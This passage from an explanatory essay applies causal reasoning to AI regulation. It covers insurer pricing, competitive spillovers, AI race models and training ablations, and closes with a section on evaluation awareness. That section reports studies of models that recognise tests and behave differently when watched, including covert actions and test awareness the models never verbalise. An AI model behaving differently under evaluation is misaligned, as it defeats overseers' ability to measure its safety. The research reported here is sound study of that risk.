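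The graph can also help identify what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenters make the cheese equally likely to appear wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

By this definition, whether something is an agent can depend on where we draw the boundary of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before, so it is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for AI systems trained by trial and error. The training process adapts to changes in what actions achieve, but the finished system generally does not, because its settings are frozen.

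Frozen systems can still behave differently in different situations, and some models can detect when they are being tested. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues also point out that language models can learn some things from the prompt alone, without retraining. They treat adaptation as a matter of degree and suggest measuring how quickly and how effectively a system adapts. By that standard, a company that rewrites its testing plan within weeks of a new law adapts faster than a legislature that takes years to amend the law.

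### Interventions before and after agents choose

Whether an agent responds to an intervention also depends on whether the agent knows about it in time. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions made before agents choose their policies from interventions made afterwards. Agents know about the first kind and can adapt to it, but under the second kind they carry on with policies they chose for a different situation. The distinction depends on what agents know when they decide, so a secret rule counts as coming afterwards even if a regulator adopts it a year before they choose their policies.

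The two kinds of intervention act on different nodes in a mechanised graph. The graph for the testing law has three ordinary nodes: required testing, the company's voluntary testing and incidents. Their mechanism nodes are the law, the company's testing policy and the effectiveness of testing. Arrows run from the law and the effectiveness of testing into the company's policy, because the company would plan differently if either changed.

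Suppose a regulator sends outside testers for a month without warning, after the company has done its own two months of testing. This intervention acts only on the required-testing node. Total testing is three months, and incidents fall by 30%. If the regulator announces the requirement in advance, the intervention acts on the law node instead. The company sees the change and cuts its own testing to 1.4 months, and incidents fall by 13%. Both interventions add a month of outside testing, so an ordinary causal diagram represents both as do(one extra month).

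A regulator can't get the larger effect indefinitely by keeping its visits secret, because companies that receive surprise visits every year will soon plan for them. Similarly, in Kenton and colleagues' account of repeated trials, the mouse can adapt to a change made in every round but not to a change made in only one. Some cases fall in between, as when a company's managers know about an audit but its engineers don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to such cases, in which each agent responds only to the interventions it can see.

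Hammond and colleagues apply their method to a real proposal. British home insurers used to attract new customers with low prices and then charge them more when they renewed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the industry, proposed banning insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. It expected fewer customers to switch insurers, renewing customers to pay less, switching customers to pay more, and customers to be better off on average.

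The model has two insurers, and a policy costs £206 to supply. About 72% of customers will switch if it saves them more than £38, enough to make up for the effort, and the rest never switch. Before the ban, each insurer charges new customers £206 and existing customers £244, just low enough to keep them from switching. The ban forces each insurer to charge all its customers the same price. A low price would win customers from the other insurer but earn less from those who never switch, so the larger insurer chooses £288 and the smaller one £250.

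In the model, switching falls as the regulator expected, from 36% of customers to about 22% if we treat all possible equilibria as equally likely. But contrary to the regulator's other two expectations, renewing customers pay more than the old £244, and the average customer is about £29 worse off. If the regulator also reduced the cost of switching to zero, every customer would pay £224 and be £20 better off than before the ban.

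In 2022 the FCA introduced the pricing rule together with measures on automatic renewal. It had estimated that home and motor insurance customers would save £4.2 billion over ten years. The FCA's later statement, *Premium hikes driven by claims costs*, reports that the reforms are having the intended effect on the gap between new and existing customers' prices. *FCA focus on retail insurance*, a summary of the official evaluation by the law firm HFW, says that the reforms were associated with lower motor insurance prices but had no relationship with home insurance prices.

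The rule itself required the narrower gap, so predicting it took little theory. The level of prices depended on how insurers would respond, and home insurance prices neither fell, as the regulator had hoped, nor rose, as they did in the model. The measures on automatic renewal may have made switching easier, so this is not a clean test of the model. Hammond and colleagues also describe the model as highly simplified.

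### Modelling the response

To forecast a policy's effects, Lucas wanted economists to model the preferences, technology and resources behind people's decisions, and to work out from these how people would behave under the new policy. Economists call such models structural. *Economic World Model* (2026) describes how his critique led to models of whole economies based on individual decisions. *ADAGE* (2025) explains that computer simulations of many interacting people face the same objection if the simulated people follow fixed rules. It proposes simulating people who learn new rules when their environment changes.

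A simple model of the testing law might assume that a company keeps adding testing until another month would cost as much as the incidents it would prevent. If outside testing is a perfect substitute for the company's own, the model predicts that a company already testing for two months will drop a full month of its own, so the law won't change the total amount of testing. When companies drop only 0.6 months, the model is incomplete. Perhaps outside testers find different problems, or some companies weren't testing to begin with.

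Once the modeller has corrected such errors, they can use the model to forecast the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Suppose a new liability law doubles what each incident costs the company. In the simple version of the model, the company adds testing until incidents have halved, because at that point another month of testing again costs as much as it saves. That takes about 1.9 extra months, since 0.7 to the power 1.9 is roughly 0.5. This forecast requires assumptions about why companies test, however much past data on testing and incidents is available.

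The forecast depends on those assumptions, and it requires the company's preferences to stay the same when the law changes. The company's beliefs must also stay the same, or change as the model describes. In an experiment published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six centres introduced a small fine. The number of late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine, whereas a model of parents who weigh costs against benefits would predict a fall. One explanation is that parents had seen lateness as an imposition on the staff and came to see it as a service they could buy. A fine for AI incidents could similarly change how engineers think about safety.

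Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that agents' goals are not generally identifiable from their behaviour. In the extreme case, any behaviour is consistent with a goal that ranks every outcome equally. More realistically, two companies might both cut their voluntary testing by 0.6 months, one because it regards testing as a pure expense and the other because it would rather spend the money on protecting its models from theft. Their records under the testing law would look the same, but they might respond very differently to the liability law.

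Experiments can narrow down the possibilities, as they do with the mouse. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents and their goals, but the proof assumes that every agent responds optimally in every situation and that experimenters can change each mechanism as they like. The second assumption fails for a company, because experimenters can't change its costs and customers at will to see how it reacts.

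A company is also made up of many people. Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if we can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. This approach may predict a company's prices well but its response to a safety law badly, if its safety team wants more testing, its sales team wants an earlier release, and the law changes which team gets its way.

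## What happens when rules for one developer change what its rivals do?

The testing law in the previous section changed the behaviour of the companies it applied to. A rule can also change the behaviour of companies it doesn't apply to, because they compete with those that must comply. This is a form of interference, and it can bias any study that uses an unregulated company to estimate what a regulated one would have done without the rule.

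Suppose two developers, A and B, would each release their next model after 12 months. A government orders A alone to do extra safety work. A takes 15 months, and B, which now has less reason to hurry, takes 13. If the government instead orders both to do the work, neither has to worry that the other will skip it and release first, and each takes 18 months.

| Who must follow the rule | A releases after | B releases after |
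|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 months | 12 months |
| A only | 15 months | 13 months |
| Both | 18 months | 18 months |

When the rule covers only A, its direct effect on A is three months (15 − 12) and its spillover effect on B is one month (13 − 12). A researcher who compares A with B will therefore find a difference of two months, which is the direct effect minus the spillover. Applying the rule to everyone has a total effect of six months (18 − 12), three times what the comparison shows. Half of that effect comes from A's own rule and half from its rival's.

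The comparison can also overstate the effect. If B had seen A's delay as an opportunity and released after 11 months, the comparison would show a difference of four months, which is more than the direct effect. The average release date of the two developers would have moved by only one month.

A developer's release date depends on its rivals' treatments as well as its own, so a developer with one rival has four potential outcomes instead of two, and a developer with four rivals has 32.

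### Job counselling in France

Spillovers can cancel most of a policy's apparent benefit. In 2007, the French Ministry of Labour began paying private agencies to give intensive counselling to people under 30 who had at least two years of higher education and had gone months without stable work. Counselling might fill jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, or it might only move some applicants ahead of others. An ordinary trial within one town can't distinguish these possibilities. If counselled job seekers take jobs from the comparison group, the programme looks more effective than it is because it has made the comparison group worse off.

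In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues randomised offers of job counselling in two stages. They sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar markets. Within each group, they randomly assigned one market to offer counselling to none of its eligible job seekers and the other four to offer it to 25%, 50%, 75% and all of them. They then randomly chose who received the offers within each market. The main results cover 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start.

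After eight months, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same markets who were not offered it. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in markets with no counselling. People with an offer were therefore about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than people in markets without the programme, a difference that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. After 12 months, the gap between people with and without an offer in the same markets had also disappeared.

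The low net effect partly reflects low take-up. According to J-PAL, only 35% of the people offered a place enrolled, and the rest faced stronger competition without any extra help. Crépon and colleagues estimated that for every 1,000 people who did enrol, 36 found stable jobs because of the programme, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 untreated people in the same areas missed out on one. A standard trial would not have measured those 48 losses and would have estimated a gain of 57 jobs.

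Crépon and colleagues warn against reading much into the apparent net loss of jobs, since the data are also consistent with no net change. The 2.1-point displacement is only weakly significant, and it comes mainly from men, for reasons they could not explain. They also found no clear sign that displacement grew when more graduates were offered counselling, but the trial had little power to detect such growth. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of them with an offer from 25% to 75% changed the share of all young job seekers with an offer by less than ten points. The stronger evidence comes from areas of high unemployment during the recession, where untreated people were 7.7 points less likely to have a stable job, as we would expect if people were competing for a limited number of vacancies.

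### Randomising whole markets

In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as villages or labour markets, and everyone in a group gets the same treatment. They can then compare treated and untreated groups to estimate the total effect, including spillovers within a group. The Indian payment-card trial worked this way. Two-stage randomisation, the French design, also varies the share of people treated in each group, so researchers can estimate direct and spillover effects separately.

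Both designs require groups that barely affect one another. Crépon and colleagues thought this was a reasonable assumption because French job seekers rarely moved for work. Only 17% of the eligible young people who found a job in a given quarter had moved to get it.

Frontier developers compete for many of the same customers, researchers and chips, so they all belong to one group, and a lottery can't create a second. A regulator could draw lots to decide which two of five companies must follow a rule, but it would see only what happens when two companies follow it. If it extended the rule to all five the next year, the effect of the extension would be mixed up with the effects of a year of technical progress. Two-stage randomisation might work for AI products sold in separate local markets, such as scheduling software for hospitals, but regulators would learn little from the results about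 a race between the largest developers.

Online platforms have millions of users, but those users share one network. A 2023 blog post, *Randomized Experiments Can't Always Detect Equilibrium Effects*, describes a hypothetical test in which Facebook shows some users a feed with more video. They enjoy the extra videos and spend more time on the site, so Facebook gives the new feed to everyone. Publishers then notice that video gets more attention and produce large amounts of bad video, and people start to leave. The test misses this because it is too small to give publishers a reason to change what they make.

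### Platforms shared by people and AI agents

AI agents make experiments on such platforms harder because the operator may not know which accounts belong to people. In *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) propose a way to estimate how human users would be affected if every account received a change, rather than none. People and agents may respond differently and influence each other.

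A classifier first estimates the probability that each account is human. The operator then sorts accounts into batches that differ in their average probability and in how much of the treatment they have received. Nobody knows which members of a batch are human, but a large batch with an average probability of 80% will be about 80% human. The operator fits an equation that relates a batch's average behaviour to its human share, its exposure to the treatment, and the treatment and recent behaviour across the whole platform. The operator can then use the equation to estimate how people would behave if everyone were treated and if nobody were.

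Overman and colleagues tested this on a simulated dating site with 200 users, half of them "people" and half bots. The treatment put a happy couple's success story in a user's feed, and the outcome was how many of four posts the user replied to or liked. The story raised this number by 0.505 among the people and lowered it by 0.418 among the bots, so the average effect was only 0.043. Standard methods gave estimates close to zero. With a moderately accurate classifier, the new method's estimate of the effect on people was off by 0.037 on average. With a more accurate classifier, the error was larger in the final round, at 0.159, apparently because the batches then varied less in the ways the method relies on.

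The same language model played all 200 users, with instructions that success stories motivate the people and that positive posts seem naive to the bots, so the opposite effects were built in. The simulation shows that the method can recover a hidden effect when its assumptions roughly hold, but it provides no evidence about how real people respond. The mathematical guarantee also requires a very large population, so that individual quirks average out, but with only five developers, the quirks of one may decide the outcome.

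### A model of an AI race

Where experiments are impossible, researchers can write down assumptions about how rivals behave and work out what follows. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
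- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1.

Each team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Ability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by neglecting safety when µ is small.

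Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

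When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team (or with complete safety, if its lead is larger than e). That is just low enough to stop the second team from gaining by cutting its own safety further. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2:

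| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Surprisingly, information about where the teams stand also tends to increase the danger. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while one without this information can only go by its average chance of winning.

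Both results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, with enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At low enmity and low µ, publishing every team's capability can also be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public, 78% if each team knows only its own, and 50% if no team knows any capability, including its own.

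### When rivals can watch each other

Each team in that model chooses its safety level once, but companies revise their plans all the time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, advances at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as that firm moves further past the threshold.

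Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, the leader stops at some distance beyond the threshold and waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. Firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and both are in between. Faster safety progress and more patient firms favour pacing.

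Their formulas also show when pacing together is more profitable than racing together. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Pacing is then more profitable if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 10% a year, which is (1 − 0.5) × 20%. But a firm might earn more still by racing while its rival waits, so a risk slightly above 10% may not be enough to sustain pacing.

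A rule's effect is hard to predict in the middle range. A modest rule might convince each firm that the other will hold back, and so move both from racing to pacing. The same rule could do almost nothing if each firm still expects the other to race. The model doesn't determine which will happen, even with exact values for the risk and the profits.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A law that made developers disclose their internal capabilities would therefore tend to reduce the danger in this model and increase it in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to an industry in which companies release products repeatedly and watch one another. But it assumes that safety advances at the same rate whatever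 the firms do, even though developers do much safety research themselves.

Recent theory is closer to the 2013 result on the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts the developers towards speed. The paper's own model divides the pressure to race into three parts, caused by impatience, risks that fall on others, and the contest itself. A rule that also binds a developer's rivals should mainly reduce the pressure caused by the contest.

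### People playing the race

Laboratory experiments can test whether people respond to rivals as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. For someone who always chose unsafe development, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

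The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk also did not predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. This fits the invented example, in which B relaxes when a rule slows A. But the researchers did not assign the rivals' choices at random, so the two players may have chosen similarly partly because of what both had experienced earlier in the game.

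The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, those who were further behind chose unsafe development more often, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment also never varied the competition, so it can't show how much more carefully people would act without a rival.

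Using AI systems instead of volunteers would make such experiments cheaper but may change the results. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models played the same game and used more extreme strategies than people did.

### Does restraint hand the lead to rivals?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that if a country or company slows down, a rival will win. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, traces this argument through American politics and industry. OpenAI, for example, told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Companies can apply the same reasoning to their own commitments. Anthropic, for instance, no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead officials to accept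 a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seems worse.

Abiri, a legal scholar, replies that giving up regulation for speed makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and he rejects all three: that the lead will last, that regulation substantially slows innovation, and that the lead will bring more security than the missing safeguards would have provided.

He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months as evidence against a lasting lead. This suggests that a few months of extra speed give little permanent advantage, but also that a country that slows down could soon fall behind. The gap narrowed while American developers faced few rules and China faced chip export controls, so it doesn't show what would have happened under stricter American regulation.

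Much of the research Abiri cites on the cost of regulation concerns environmental rules, which have generally had small effects on competitiveness. It is hard to know how far this applies to AI, because a car maker can usually recover from a delay of a few months, while the argument about rivals assumes that a frontier developer can't.

His third objection is that a lead offers little protection against dangers that spread across borders. He expects cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. If every country drops its safeguards to keep up with the others, they all become less safe.

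In the 2013 race model, a rule that binds only the leading team can let a rival win and still make disaster less likely. Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse such a rule, but we can work out its effect from their assumptions. Take two teams with maximum enmity and public capabilities, where the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without a rule, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If a rule forces the leader alone to be completely safe, the second team can win with a safety level just below 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. If the rule binds both teams, the leader wins and the risk is zero.

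The leader would still oppose a rule that applied only to itself. Its expected payoff would fall from 0.2 to zero, because at maximum enmity it gains nothing from a rival's success. A bystander who mainly fears a disaster would prefer the rule.

That result depends on the second team taking as much care as it can while still winning. If that team never took precautions, a rule on the leader alone would raise the chance of disaster from 80% to 100%.

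## What can experiments isolate inside the building and testing of a model?

A researcher can train the same small model twice and change only one thing, whereas a government can't run the same year with and without a new safety law. In this kind of experiment, called an ablation, researchers remove or replace one component of an AI system, retrain or retest it, and see what difference the change makes. Few experiments on AI development come closer to Mill's method of difference.

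### How an ablation works

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new way of representing word order makes this learning more efficient. She trains two models on the same text with the same amount of compute (the number of calculations in the training run), one with the new method and one with the old. She then measures each model's loss, its average prediction error on text that neither model has seen.

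Both runs use random numbers to set the model's starting values and to shuffle the text. A single number called a random seed determines them all, so giving both runs the same seed removes one source of accidental difference. She then repeats both runs with other seeds. If models trained with the same method but different seeds differ as much as models trained with different methods, she has no good evidence that the new method helps.

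Researchers often express the result as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs three units of compute to reach a certain loss and the new one needs two, the gain is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5×.

It is hard to compare two training methods while keeping everything else the same. The learning rate controls how much the model changes at each step of training, and the best rate for one method may be poor for another. If researchers reuse the rate that suits the new method, the old method will look worse than it is. Careful researchers therefore tune each method separately, but then the result depends on how thoroughly they search for good settings. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that one popular training procedure was 1.67 times as efficient as an older one, but they also cite work in which better settings almost closed the gap.

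### Components that depend on each other

An ablation measures what a component contributes to one particular recipe. Suppose a developer has improved two components, A and B, and records how long a model takes to reach a target loss with each combination:

| Recipe | Days of training |
|---|---|
| Neither improvement | 24 |
| A only | 20 |
| B only | 20 |
| Both | 10 |

Improvements A and B together save 14 days. Removing either one from the full recipe adds 10 days, while adding either one alone to the old recipe saves only 4. Summing the two removal results would therefore give a joint saving of 20 days, and summing the two addition results would give 8. The individual measurements are all correct, but A and B work better together, so the number of days A saves depends on whether B is present.

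Multiplying the two components' separate gains overstates their combined gain here. Removing either component doubles the training time, which suggests a combined gain of 4×, but the real gain is 24 ÷ 10, or 2.4×. If the two components did the same job, multiplying would understate the combined gain, because removing one would make little difference while the other remained.

The complete solution is to train a model with every combination of components. That takes four runs for two components, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten, not counting repeats with different seeds.

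### Where the gains in efficiency came from

The best-known estimate of progress in training methods comes from observational data rather than experiments. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed hundreds of published models and concluded that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. But newer models in such a dataset also tend to be much larger, and Gundlach and colleagues report that one critic thinks correcting for this could cut the estimate by about a factor of ten.

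Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000× gain piece by piece. They ablated a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A newer way of representing word order gave a gain of 1.44×, a change in where the model rescales its internal signals gave 1.87×, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave 1.17×. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%.

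Multiplying the separate gains from four such changes predicts a combined gain of 3.55×, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, they measured only 1.33×. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and measured 7.9× where multiplication predicted 21.7×. These measured figures come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives 2.7× for the four changes and 5.9× for the LSTM comparison. The separate gains also came from individual runs, so 2.7× may be the fairer comparison with 3.55×, and it implies a much weaker interaction between the changes.

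Either way, the individual changes explain little of the total at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues reached only about 76×, even after adding other researchers' estimates for changes they had not tested themselves, such as better data.

Their explanation is that some improvements are worth more in larger training runs. They trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the results to the formula

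L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, 1.9 is the loss that no model could avoid, and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. On these fits, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time compute rises tenfold. Extending the curves to the amount of compute that was typical of notable models in 2023 gives the following gains:

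| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352× |
| Better division of compute between model size and amount of text | 3.7× |
| Other changes included in the total | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two changes depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total when gains are measured logarithmically, which suits gains that multiply. The second figure comes from a calculation that assumes developers used to follow influential but mistaken advice about model size. Gundlach and colleagues say they don't know how many did.

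The first figure is also fragile, because it extends the curves to about 100,000 times as much compute as the experiments used. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with performance held at its measured level inside the experimental range, the total would be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, compared with the original 22,000×. Ho and colleagues had also considered changes in the exponents but left them out of their main model because the historical data suggested that the effect was small.

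Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, discusses the new results in an Epoch AI newsletter essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He accepts that scale probably matters, but he calls the extrapolation heroic and thinks better training data explains much of the rest. One reason he gives is that models improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods alone would not explain.

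Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the role of data directly. They chose one published model recipe and one published collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained a model on each of the 49 combinations. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, because loss on one set of text is a poor way to compare models trained on different sets. At their largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0×, compared with 3.7× for the change in model recipe.

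The paper describes the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the gains in compute fall well short of multiplying, as independent gains would. Their product would be about 44×, while the paper's estimate for both changes together is 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Most of the grid also uses only one seed for each combination.

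Patel and Han warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything. If so, a small ablation would exaggerate the value of better data. Small ablations can also miss real benefits. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports 64 training runs with up to 8 billion parameters, all on the same data. These runs revealed differences between designs that are barely visible in the smaller runs typical of university research. At the largest size, one added component reduced the amount of training text needed by about 30%.

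Whenever a frontier developer trains a new flagship model, it chooses the recipe using small ablations, trains the large model once, and never sees how that model would have turned out with another recipe. Gundlach and colleagues note that even finding the best settings for each design becomes infeasible at that size.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if most gains depend on scale, a legal limit on the size of training runs would hold back progress for longer than the 22,000× figure suggests, because better methods would do less to make up for the missing compute. It also argues that allowing larger runs while discouraging research on methods would be less effective, because the best methods would become easier to spot. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, may also gain more with scale. Two studies put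 their advantage at 7× and 20× in large runs, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assume 2×. All of this evidence concerns the first stage of training, and Forethought calls the scale dependence of later stages deeply uncertain.

### Models that recognise tests

People often change their behaviour when they know they are being watched, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. The AI counterpart is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use, which may lead it to behave differently in the two. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) use "aware" only for what a model's output suggests and don't claim that it resembles human awareness. Training may already have produced different responses to the two situations, even though a finished model doesn't revise its policy as a company does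 after a new law.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a developer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it treats as tests and 10% of the cases it treats as real. It recognises 60% of tests and mistakes 5% of real cases for tests. It therefore misbehaves in 5.2% of tests (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%) and 9.6% of real cases (0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10%). The developer then adds a safety measure whose only effect is that the model recognises 90% of tests. Misbehaviour in testing falls by nearly half, to 2.8%, but users are no safer because the rate in real use is still 9.6%.

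To avoid this mistake, testers need to know how often a model recognises tests and how much that changes its behaviour. Both are hard to measure. Testers usually search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this method would have been misleading. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of tests, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

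Another method uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, fitted probes to six open models. The best probe for each model would distinguish a test prompt from a real user's message more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 94% of the models' answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and a prompt's probe score poorly predicted whether the answer would show such awareness. The probes may partly detect style, since test questions and users' messages differ in many ways.

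Heidari and colleagues also followed one family of models through training. For the larger model, the share of answers with any sign of awareness of the test rose from 0.9% after the first stage to 3.4% after training on example answers and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. In the smaller model, the share also rose at first, then levelled off at about 3%. A developer that compares test results before and after such training may therefore be comparing models that differ in how often they recognise the test.

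To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the recognition itself. Abdelnabi and Salem wrote pairs of harmful requests, identical except that one named a plausible website and the other an obviously fictional one. They used the models' reasoning about these requests to find an internal pattern associated with test awareness, then edited the models to strengthen or weaken it. In one model, strengthening the pattern raised the share of answers showing awareness from 18% to 58%, and weakening it lowered the share to under 1%.

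Abdelnabi and Salem found that changing the models' awareness of being tested had no significant effect on how often they complied with two of the three sets of harmful tasks. On the third set, which required the models to use tools, stronger awareness made them more likely to carry out harmful tasks that were plainly hypothetical. When the tasks included realistic details, the effect varied by model, and weakening awareness doubled one model's rate of harmful actions. A model that recognises a test can therefore appear either safer or more dangerous than it is.

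Other researchers have edited a model's written reasoning instead. Donnelly and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite a 2026 study of open models in which similar edits had little or no effect on the answers.

None of these edits is a perfectly clean intervention. In Woodward's terms, an edit should affect behaviour only by changing whether the model treats the situation as a test, but editing a network can also change other things. One of Heidari and colleagues' models returned empty answers when they made the edit too strong.

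A developer can also tell the model that it is in a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answers whenever it thought it was being tested, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. The sign appeared on 99.7% of answers to a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but on only 5% of answers to a standard set of harmful requests. When the instructions stated that the conversation was an evaluation, the sign appeared on 94% of answers to the harmful requests. In simulated office tasks that tempt a model to misbehave, the same statement raised the sign's frequency only from 0.2% to 0.4%. The researchers then used three families of methods to try to predict the sign from the model's internal activity, but none did consistently better than chance.

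Better tests may help show which clues lead a model to recognise that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collects tasks from real use and runs them in the test environment, to separate clues in the task from clues in the surroundings. If a model still recognises the test when the task is real, rewriting the tasks won't prevent this.

If testers knew how often a model misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested and when it doesn't, they could reweight the two rates to predict how often it would misbehave in real use, as researchers reweight trial results for a new population. But they would also need to know how often the model mistakes real use for a test, which they cannot reliably measure. Until they can, a fall in misbehaviour during testing is weak evidence of a fall in real use, especially if the same change in training could have made the tests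 easier to recognise.

### Random interventions during a task

Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks in steps using tools such as a customer database. A company that uses an agent has to decide when to check its work. Checking every step is expensive, and records of past checks can be misleading because people tend to check the steps that look risky.

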